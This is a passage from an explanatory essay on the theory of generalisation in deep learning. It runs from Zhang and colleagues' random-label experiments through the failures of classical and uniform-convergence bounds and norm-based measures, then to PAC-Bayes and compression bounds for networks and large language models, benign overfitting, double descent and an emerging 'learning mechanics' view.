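Theorists had doubted since the 1990s that such bounds could explain neural networks, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts. A simple experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the problem much harder to ignore. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), they trained standard image classifiers on ordinary data and then on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. A photograph of a frog might now be labelled "lorry". No rule connects such labels to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

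Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The networks were small versions of two convolutional designs, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each had between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. All four reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels, and did nearly as well on the random ones:

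| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The researchers didn't adjust the learning rate for the random labels, and training time increased by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of more than a million random labels. Its accuracy on new photographs was 0.11 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

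Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each image in a different order, or replaced them with random noise, and the networks still fitted the training set perfectly. A convolutional network's built-in locality evidently doesn't stop it from memorising images that have no local structure. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so a network could learn from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

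Overparameterised models are usually regularised, which means changing the training to discourage overfitting. The researchers tested data augmentation, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which switches off random units during training). On CIFAR-10, Inception scored 89.05 per cent with augmentation and weight decay and 85.75 per cent without either. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent when the researchers removed all three. Accuracy with augmentation alone was 72.95 per cent, so most of the loss came from removing augmentation.

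Even so, 59.80 per cent is about 600 times the accuracy of guessing. Regularisation also didn't reliably prevent memorising. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels with dropout and weight decay, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

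They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels to $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction first projects the inputs onto a line, which puts them in order. Each hidden unit has a threshold just before one of the inputs, and responds to that input and all later ones. Only the first unit responds to the first input, so its output weight can produce the first label. The second unit's weight can then correct the second label without changing the first, and so on. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the researchers cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, 102,352 weights are enough. The smallest network in the table has more than eleven times as many.

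### What the experiment rules out

Rademacher complexity is the average success of a set of functions at fitting coin flips, and Zhang and colleagues had more or less measured it. Their labels had ten or a thousand possible values instead of two, but they expected the same result for two-class problems. If the network can fit nearly any sequence of flips, $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H})$ is close to 1. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound for a network that fits its training data becomes

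$$L(h) \;\le\; 0 + 1 + 0.02 = 1.02$$

The error rate on new examples is therefore at most 102 per cent, which is true of any classifier. The Inception network had a test error of 14.25 per cent after training on true labels and 90.22 per cent after training on random ones, but the bound is the same for both. Bounds based on VC dimension fail for the same reason, because a network that can label its training examples in every possible way has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of those examples.

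The architecture, number of parameters, optimiser and regularisation settings were the same in both runs, so they can't by themselves explain why one network generalised and the other didn't. Uniform stability, a limit on how much the trained function can change when one training example changes, can't explain it either, because it is a property of the training algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels.

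An explanation could still involve the labels or the particular function that training finds. For instance, gradient descent might find smaller weights with true labels than with random ones, and the set of networks with small weights might have a low Rademacher complexity. The network's design may also matter in combination with the data. Inception scored 33 points higher than the three-layer network on the same true labels, although both could memorise random ones.

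Defenders of the classical theory can point out that its theorems are still correct. The classical bound has to hold for every distribution of data, including one with random labels, where no learner can generalise, so it is necessarily vacuous for a learner that can fit anything. On this view, the theory describes the worst case, and natural images are an easier one. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means that something the bound leaves out must explain why large networks generalise.

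*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) offers a more practical reply, with tight bounds based on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. Once training has finished, the network is a single fixed function, so the bound doesn't have to allow for the other functions that training could have chosen. With 10,000 validation images, there is a 99 per cent probability that the network's true error is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured error. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the classifier, but like the digit network's test score, it doesn't explain why the network generalises.

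### Bounds that grow with more data

After 2016, many theorists tried to repair the bounds by replacing the number of parameters with the size of the trained weights. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that smaller weights need not mean better generalisation. In a linear model that starts from zero, gradient descent ends at the fit with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. One such model had a test error of 1.2 per cent on MNIST and a norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images, the error halved but the norm rose to 390. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the two models had different inputs.

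Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined the newer bounds more closely. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one of them limits the generalisation gap to

$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{d}\lVert W_k\rVert_2 \;\times\; \text{dist}$$

$B$ is the greatest length of an input vector, $d$ the number of layers and $h$ their width. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest on nearly all training examples. The spectral norm $\lVert W_k\rVert_2$ is the most that layer $k$'s weights can stretch a vector, and "dist" measures how far the weights have moved from their random starting values. The bound has $\sqrt{n}$ in its denominator, so it should shrink as the training set grows.

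"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports experiments in which a bound based on spectral norms grew with the number of training examples, $n$. Five-layer networks were trained on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms rose in proportion to $n$, and the bound rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, using ten times as many images would cut test error by nearly two-thirds but increase the bound almost fivefold. Older bounds based on parameter counts were far too large, but they did shrink with more data.

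The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches of images, so the problem depends on the training settings. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged this but still suspected that such a bad failure in an ordinary setting came from uniform convergence itself, the tool behind all these bounds.

### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Shrinking $\mathcal{H}$ to the functions that gradient descent is likely to find can tighten a uniform convergence bound. Nagarajan and Kolter shrank it as far as possible, keeping only the functions that training produces from typical training sets. They proved that the bound can still be vacuous even when all of these functions have a tiny test error.

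Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The signal $x_1$ equals $2yu$, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise $x_2$ consists of $D$ random numbers, with $D$ much larger than $n$. Each has mean 0 and variance $32/D$, so the squared length of $x_2$ is about 32. The classifier computes $w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2$ and predicts the sign of the result. Its weights start at zero, and one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives

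$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_2^{(i)}$$

For any input, the signal contributes $2nu\cdot 2yu = 4y$. The contribution of the noise depends on whether the input was in the training set. The noise in a new input is nearly at right angles to all the training noise, so it contributes almost nothing, typically about 0.3 in either direction if $D$ is 10,000 times $n$. A training input's own noise is part of the sum $w_2$, and its product with itself contributes about $32y$. For inputs with the label +1, this gives:

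| Input | Signal | Noise | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier correctly labels its training examples and nearly all new ones. But it mislabels every example in a copy of its training set in which the sign of all the noise is reversed. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so this reversed set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

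A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction $\delta$ of possible training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most a quarter, for at least half of all training sets, neither the set nor its reversed copy is excluded. Training on such a set yields a classifier with a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the reversed copy. The difference is close to 1, so the bound cannot be much lower than 1. Shrinking $\mathcal{H}$ further would not help, because every classifier left in it already has a low true error.

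This classifier isn't opaque at all, since a formula gives every weight and the table shows why it generalises. Uniform convergence still fails here, so the failure of uniform convergence for a neural network doesn't show that the network's success can't be explained.

There is no such formula for a real network, so Nagarajan and Kolter ran an experiment. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Then they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 60,000. Yet its test error kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that gradient descent finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training examples.

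A defender of classical theory can reply that setting $w_2$ to zero in the linear example leaves a classifier that has few parameters and a useful bound, and that agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs. Adding the small rate of disagreement to that bound gives a guarantee for the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter object that a bound on a modified classifier does not fully explain the original. This objection seems weak in the linear example, because the disagreement is easy to calculate. It is stronger for a deep network, because nobody knows how to split its weights into signal and noise.

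They also state two limits of their result. First, it applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the true error can be above or below the training error, while a guarantee only has to rule out a true error much higher than the training error. They add that it is difficult to make existing tools one-sided. Second, the result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

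### Tests on thousands of networks

If networks with smaller norms consistently had smaller generalisation gaps, the norm would be an important clue even if the bound containing it was vacuous. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested whether such measures track generalisation in more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 or photographs of house numbers and varied seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate. For each network they computed 40 measures that other researchers had proposed.

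They scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks. Leaving aside ties, the score is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} - \text{pairs ranked wrongly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where a correct ranking gives the higher value to the network with the larger gap. A perfect measure scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. This score can reward a measure for the wrong reason. An imaginary measure that detected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.362. The researchers therefore also compared networks that differed in just one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth detector scored only 0.11 on this stricter test.

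Many of the norm-based measures had negative scores, meaning that networks with higher values tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what the bounds would suggest. This happened especially when the training procedure was noisy, and the product of spectral norms did particularly badly. Sharpness measures, which record how much the loss rises when the weights shift slightly, did best overall, and Jiang and colleagues called them promising.

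Measures that predict generalisation well on average can still fail completely in particular conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looked for such failures in 24 measures derived from the earlier study, using 1.6 million rankings. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental condition. Some were fairly reliable in 90 per cent of conditions on the house numbers dataset alone, but none was reliable across both datasets. These exceptions matter because a theory of why networks generalise has to account for them, even if an engineer might accept a measure that usually works.

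### Measures that change when the network's performance does not

In *Position* (October 2025), Zhang and Louis argued that many of these measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter them greatly but hardly affect test error. (Shuofeng Zhang is not the Zhang of the random-label experiments.) One of their main examples is the path norm, which many researchers consider the best norm-based measure. To compute it, one squares every weight, gives the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs, divides by $n$ and takes the square root.

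They trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on between 100 and 50,000 small images of clothing. With ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, the path norm was close to 0.1 and did not consistently rise or fall. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of 10,000 as they added data. The test errors were similar in all three cases.

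The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. It drifted down with ordinary gradient descent but rose about a hundredfold with Adam. Another experiment randomised a growing share of the labels, which makes the task harder. As that share grew, the path norm fell with a learning rate of 0.001 but rose with a rate of 0.1.

To compare measures, Zhang and Louis looked at pairs of networks whose test errors differed by no more than one percentage point, and calculated how much each measure typically differed within a pair. They covered two datasets, three designs, seven learning rates and two optimisers, with eight random starts for each combination of settings. Converted from logarithms, some of their median results are:

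| Measure | Typical ratio between networks with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.2 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

Their most telling experiment used a network in which multiplying all the trainable weights by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, because special layers rescale the signals. They proved that two training schedules, one with a fixed learning rate and one with an exponentially rising rate, can produce identical functions at every step while the weights grow much larger under the second. When they made the learning rate rise faster, the path norm and several other measures increased by many orders of magnitude, while test error barely changed. Two networks that compute the same function generalise equally well,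 so a measure that differs between them must depend on something other than generalisation.

The paper also considers objections to its position. One is that a good measure should be sensitive to the optimiser, because different optimisers find different functions. Zhang and Louis agree, and criticise only measures that change when predictions and test error stay almost the same. Another objection is that newer versions of the measures already correct for the scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested some corrected versions, such as the path norm divided by the margin, and these also reversed direction. Their evidence against using such measures in their current form is strong, but it comes from image classifiers on small datasets. It also shows that stability is weak evidence that a measure explains why large networks generalise, since the most stable measure in the table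 is the number of parameters, which nobody considers a good explanation.

In tests, one PAC-Bayes bound correctly ranked MNIST, a set of clothing images and CIFAR-10 by difficulty. The bound depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. The calculation approximates the network by an infinitely wide one, so it leaves out feature learning and any effect of the optimiser. But PAC-Bayes is a branch of learning theory that dates from the 1990s, so the bound's success counts against the claim that the older theory has nothing useful to offer for large networks.

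## The view that older theory already explains generalisation

Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes theory and an even older, simpler bound explain most of what people find puzzling about large networks. In his words, "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail for networks that can fit random labels, but he thinks this shows only that the size of the set of functions a network can compute was the wrong thing to measure. PAC-Bayes theory never relied on that measure. A learner can choose from an enormous set and still generalise if it strongly prefers simple functions.

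### A polynomial with 151 coefficients

Textbooks usually advise fitting a few points with a low-order polynomial, such as a straight line or a parabola. Wilson instead uses a polynomial of order 150 and penalises each coefficient more heavily the higher its order:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j=0}^{150} 2^j w_j^2, \qquad f(x)=\sum_{j=0}^{150} w_j x^j$$

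A small $\sigma$ forces the curve to pass very close to every point. The penalty then decides between the many curves that do.

Take the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line $y = x$ passes through all three, and so do $x^3$ and $x^{149}$. Their penalties are 2, 8 and about $7\times10^{44}$. Mixtures of odd powers also fit if their coefficients add up to 1, and the cheapest is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}x + \tfrac{3}{16}x^3 + \tfrac{3}{64}x^5 + \dots$$

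with a penalty of 1.5. Wilson writes that for points on a line the model will prefer the line itself, which is only roughly true with so few points. At $x = 0.5$ the cheapest curve has the value 0.40, and the line has 0.50. With the same penalty on every coefficient, the cheapest curve would use all 75 odd powers equally, and its value at 0.5 would be below 0.01. Both versions of the model can compute exactly the same functions, so the difference comes entirely from the preference.

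Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias because it favours some functions without ruling any out. Low-order polynomials and convolutional networks have hard biases. His order-150 polynomial fitted two smooth curves reasonably well and also fitted pure noise perfectly, so a bound based on Rademacher complexity would be useless for it. In a smaller test with 10 to 100 training points, a 15th-order polynomial with a growing penalty did at least as well as a parabola and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial on all three problems.

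Engineers can soften a network's hard rules in the same way. They could start with a fully connected network and penalise the weights that a convolutional network lacks and any differences between weights that it would share. Wilson reports that a more practical version of this idea often worked as well as a hard rule when the data had an exact symmetry, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

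Classical theory already contained a similar idea. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) describes structural risk minimisation, which trades training error against a chosen measure of complexity. Its guarantee depends on the richness of the set of functions no more complex than the best one, so allowing more complex functions does not weaken it. The paper also explains that every learner needs some preference among functions, because for any learning rule there is a distribution of data on which it does little better than guessing, even though a perfect function exists. Wilson complains that people mostly used structural risk minimisation to pick a model of moderate size, when they could have used an unlimited one.

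### From a preference to a guarantee

The countable hypothesis bound turns such a preference into a limit on the generalisation gap. Before seeing any data, we give each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, and the weights add up to at most 1. The set of functions must be countable, which holds for networks on a computer because the computer stores every parameter with finite precision.

For a single function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $n$ independent training examples make it look much better than it is. If the error on each example lies in a range of width $\Delta$, then

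$$\Pr\big[L(h) \ge \hat{L}(h) + t\big] \;\le\; e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$$

We can choose a different allowance $t$ for each function, so that the right-hand side equals $\delta P(h)$. Solving for $t$ gives the last term of the bound below. The chance that any function at all exceeds its own allowance is then at most the sum of all the $\delta P(h)$, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

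$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat{L}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

and this includes whichever function training finds. The classical bounds gave every function in the set the same allowance. Here a function with a large weight gets a small allowance, and adding billions of functions with tiny weights hardly affects it. The weights need not describe reality or play any part in training. Badly chosen weights only make the bound loose.

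One natural choice gives more weight to functions that fit in a small file. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a function stored in $C$ bits has

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} \;\le\; C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$$

The term $2\ln C$ accounts for encoding the file's length. The shortest program that computes $h$ would give the best bound. Its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, which no algorithm can compute in general, but the length of any working file is an upper limit on it.

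Suppose there are one million training examples, errors lie between 0 and 1, and we want 95 per cent confidence, so $\delta = 0.05$. A model with 12.5 million parameters of 32 bits each takes up 400 million bits. Multiplying by $\ln 2$ gives about 277 million, dividing by $2n$ gives 139, and the square root is 11.8. The bound says that the error rate is at most 1,180 percentage points above the training error, which is vacuous. If the same model can be compressed to 50,000 bits, the calculation gives

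$$\sqrt{\frac{34{,}657 + 22 + 3}{2{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.13$$

A compressed model with a training error of 5 per cent would then have a true error of at most about 18 per cent. The allowance reaches 1 at about 2.9 million bits, so a model needs to fit into fewer than 2.9 bits per training example for the bound to be informative.

The bound also handles random labels correctly. A file that reproduces a million random yes-or-no labels needs about a million bits, because random labels have no shorter description. The allowance for a file of that size is about 0.59, so the bound guarantees nothing better than the 0.5 error of guessing.

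### What PAC-Bayes adds

The countable bound counts every bit in the file, including bits that hardly affect the network's answers. PAC-Bayes can leave these out. It bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, and it replaces the bit count with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(Q\|P)$, which measures how far $Q$ departs from the weights $P$ fixed in advance. If 10,000 of the 50,000 bits could take any values without harm, $Q$ can leave them random. The divergence is then 40,000 bits, and the allowance falls to 0.12.

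Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a sharper form of the theorem:

$$\text{kl}\big(\hat{L}(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\text{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}, \qquad \text{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Here $\hat{L}(Q)$ and $L(Q)$ are the average error rates on training and new examples. This form helps most when the training error is close to zero. In the case with a million training examples, a complexity term of 50,000 bits and no training errors would limit the true error to about 3.4 per cent, compared with 13 per cent from the square-root formula.

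They trained fully connected networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and there were 55,000 training images. After ordinary training, they surrounded the weights with a bell-shaped distribution and used gradient descent to adjust its centre and widths until the bound was as low as they could make it. They centred $P$ on the random weights from which training had started. Results for a network with 600 hidden units were:

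| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the trained network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Test error with randomly perturbed weights | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence, in bits | about 7,400 | about 290,000 |
| Bound on the perturbed network's error | 16.1% | vacuous |

With true labels, the bound's complexity term was about one bit for every 63 parameters. The error bounds for the other networks ranged from 17.0 to 22.3 per cent. Unlike VC dimension, this bound distinguishes a network trained on true labels from the same network trained on random ones.

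The guarantee covers a network that draws its weights at random for each prediction. The original trained network lies well inside the region from which the weights are drawn, but the theorem does not bound its error. Wilson correctly rejects the idea that PAC-Bayes applies only to random networks, since $Q$ can put all its probability on a single one, but the bound then becomes nearly the same as the countable bound and loses the saving from bits that don't matter. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that they could not fully explain the generalisation they saw. Wilson also cites a tighter bound from 2022, of 16.6 per cent on the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters. This classifier was trained in a specially compressed form.

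### Guarantees for language models

A language model's loss is usually measured in bits per token. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of 1/8, the loss for that token is 3 bits. A single token given a very low probability can make the loss arbitrarily large, so the bound above does not apply directly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits the loss by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into every prediction. It also treats whole documents as the training examples, because the tokens within a document depend on each other.

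Their main test used the design of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it from scratch in a form called SubLoRA, which starts from random weights that a short seed can regenerate and adjusts only a short list of numbers. Fixed random matrices expand this list into thin matrices, whose products are added to the network's large weight matrices. The file therefore only needs to store the list and a few settings.

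| Model | Bound, bits per token | Loss on new documents, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in SubLoRA form | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Trained normally | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | | 15.62 |

The model with the useful guarantee performed much worse than the one without it and often produced ungrammatical text. The upper bound on its rate of choosing the wrong next token was 96.41 per cent, compared with an error rate of 99.99 per cent for guessing. The bound did respond to structure in the text, becoming vacuous for this error when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each sequence before training.

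They also reported that larger models had better bounds, but the evidence is weak. Between 124 million and 849 million parameters, the bound on bits per token varied only from 11.95 to 12.12, and the bound on wrong tokens showed no clear trend. They searched far fewer settings for the larger models, so the best achievable bounds for those models may be lower.

The following year, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gave non-vacuous bounds for Meta's LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers didn't retrain the models. They used publicly available versions with each weight rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits, which still produce good text. At 2 bits per weight, the largest model takes about 140 billion bits, but the researchers counted each token as an example and had 1.2 trillion of them, so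 the model takes about 0.12 bits per token.

Counting tokens limits the bound to the model's average loss when a new next token is drawn for each passage in the training data. It does not cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different words could plausibly follow most passages, so a model cannot do well on this measure by memorising. They also found that an estimate of the measure had a 97.9 per cent correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models of several sizes on other tasks. This correlation is reassuring, but it is an empirical finding that the bound does not guarantee.

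They also found that compressing models further degraded recall of memorised facts faster than recognition of regular patterns. This fits the theory well, since regular patterns have shorter descriptions than arbitrary facts.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) considered models whose size and training data are balanced to make the best use of a given amount of computation. Their bound on the generalisation gap depends on the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss, and the error from rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits. As such models grow, the number of parameters per token stays constant and the other two quantities fall, so the bound shrinks. They argue that the rounding error falls because the rate at which a model takes in new information grows more slowly than its capacity.

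The bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 cover compressed versions of the models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) claims to give bounds for the trained network without modifying it.

### Fitting noise without harm

Benign overfitting means fitting the training data perfectly, including its noise, and still predicting new examples well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe the fitted function in their examples as the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that fits the noise at the training points but does almost no harm elsewhere.

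A linear model can do this. Suppose an outcome is $y = 2z + e$, where $z$ is +1 or −1 and the noise $e$ has a typical size of 1. Each of the 1,000 training examples includes $z$ and a million weak features, which are tiny random numbers that are unrelated to $y$ and whose squares add up to about 10. With so many weights, infinitely many settings fit every outcome exactly, and we choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

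If the weight on $z$ is $w_1$, the weak features have to make up the remainder $y_i - w_1z_i$ for each example. The weak features of any two examples are nearly at right angles, so the model can correct each example almost separately, at a cost of one-tenth of the squared remainder. The total to minimise is therefore

$$w_1^2 + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}(y_i - w_1z_i)^2$$

This is ordinary least squares with a mild penalty on $w_1$, and the solution is $w_1 \approx 2000/1010 \approx 1.98$, close to the true value of 2. The model has fitted the noise in every training example, but on a new example the weak features typically change the prediction by only about 0.03.

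Bartlett and colleagues give conditions for this in a broad class of linear regressions. The data must vary strongly in only a few directions, which the prediction depends on, and weakly in a great many others, which absorb the noise. With only a few thousand weak directions, the training noise would distort new predictions.

Wilson also repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, using a Gaussian process, an older method that works with a probability distribution over functions. It fitted every label, and its test performance declined gradually as more labels were wrong, much as a neural network's does. So neither behaviour is unique to deep learning. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that deep networks also divide into a simple part and a spiky part, but they describe extending this to realistic networks as an open problem.

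### Why the error rises and falls again

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit the training data, and then falls again. It became prominent in deep learning after 2019, but Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

The peak is easy to reproduce with two training examples and two features. The true outcome equals the first feature. The examples are (1, 1.00) and (1, 1.01), and their recorded outcomes are 1.0 and 1.1, so the second is off by 0.1. Only the weights −9 and 10 fit both. For a new example (1, 0.5), they predict −4, but the correct answer is 1. If the model has a third feature, with values 0 and 1 in the two training examples, many sets of weights fit both examples. The smallest is about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the third feature is 0 in the new example, these weights predict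 0.75. The larger model does better because it can fit the small error without large weights.

The same thing happens on average with random features. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcomes contain noise of variance 1, the noise adds the following amounts to the squared error on new examples when there are 100 training examples:

| Number of features | Added squared error |
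|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

These figures come from the standard formulas, $D/(n-D-1)$ for $D$ features below the peak and $n/(D-n-1)$ above it. They leave out the first descent, which occurs because additional features help the model capture the real pattern. They also leave out a drawback of very large models. If the pattern is spread evenly over all the features, the smallest weights that fit the data understate it more as features are added, so a low total error still requires a few strong features like $z$.

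Above the peak, the result depends on choosing the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly, as gradient descent does in linear models when it starts from zero. Lafon and Thomas (2021) give the proof for linear least squares in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination. Any other perfect fit equals the one gradient descent reaches plus a component at right angles to all the training inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, that component makes the weights longer.

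Wilson compared a linear model with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and found double descent in both. He also tracked their effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights would noticeably raise the training loss. As the models grew, it rose until the test error peaked, and then both fell. He takes this to mean that the models beyond the peak are simpler in the sense that matters for generalisation, despite having more parameters.

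Deep networks also show a version of double descent during training, which the linear examples explain less well. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. The deepest network learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 passes through the data. It then learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000, then fell again. The two shallower networks eventually fitted the wrong labels equally well, but their test loss never fell a second time. Fitting the wrong labels was therefore not enough to make the overfitting benign. Kubo and colleagues say the mechanism in deep networks is still not fully understood.

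### What a bound leaves unexplained

A compression bound shows that a particular trained network has a short description and must therefore generalise to some extent, but it does not explain why training found such a network. Gerbelot and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of finding one with the set of all functions that a program of at most $T$ bits can compute. The set has a capacity of about $T$, so a number of examples proportional to $T$ is enough to learn any function in it, but no algorithm can find the program with the lowest training error. Statistical theory already explained why short programs generalise, so the surprising part is that gradient descent finds compressible networks at all, and in a reasonable time.

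Wilson answers that in large networks, the parameter settings that generalise well take up far more space than those that overfit, so a simple search can find them. If so, that still leaves the question of why they take up more space. He concedes that it is still an open question why larger models seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

He also rejects the criticism that the bounds describe unrealistic models. He argues that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that either way we learn something about a network from the fact that it can be compressed. This is convincing for the rounded LLaMA 2 models, which people use, but much less so for the SubLoRA version of GPT-2, which needs more than twice as many bits per token as the normal version. His second point does not help there either, because the researchers trained the SubLoRA model separately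 instead of compressing the better one.

A bound also does not identify which inputs the network will get wrong. If sevens make up a tenth of all digits, a network with an error of 3.4 per cent could be misreading a third of the sevens. The bound gives no guarantee under distribution shift, and it does not make the network less opaque. A file of 50,000 bits is small, but a person who read all of it would not learn how the network recognises a seven.

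Wilson names several aspects of deep learning that his account leaves open, including representation learning. A polynomial combines fixed powers of $x$, but a neural network also learns the features that it combines. For example, it can learn to treat two photographs of faces turned at the same angle as similar even when their pixels have little in common. Other methods can learn features too, and Wilson says it is not entirely clear why neural networks do it so efficiently.

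Another is mode connectivity. If researchers train the same network twice from different random starts, they can usually find a simple path between the two sets of weights along which the training loss stays close to zero. The networks along this path give different answers on some test examples. Wilson also lists in-context learning, where a transformer trained only to continue text can forecast a series of numbers about as well as models built for forecasting. He also wants to know which choices of $P$ would bring the bounds closer to the errors that networks actually make.

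## The view that a physics-like theory of training is emerging

Compression bounds do not explain why gradient descent finds compressible networks. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that the explanation has to come from a close study of training, and that a theory of training is already taking shape. They call it learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe motion. The parameters $\theta$ move during training, and the gradient of the loss acts on them much as a force acts on an object.

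Learning mechanics is an attempt to predict the average behaviour of training, whereas generalisation bounds cover the worst case. A successful theory of this kind could be applied to Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST classifier. Given the network's design, its training settings and some statistics of the images, it would predict a test error close to the measured one, which was far below their bound. It would not guarantee that a particular network stays near that figure. It would leave out most details of the weights, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

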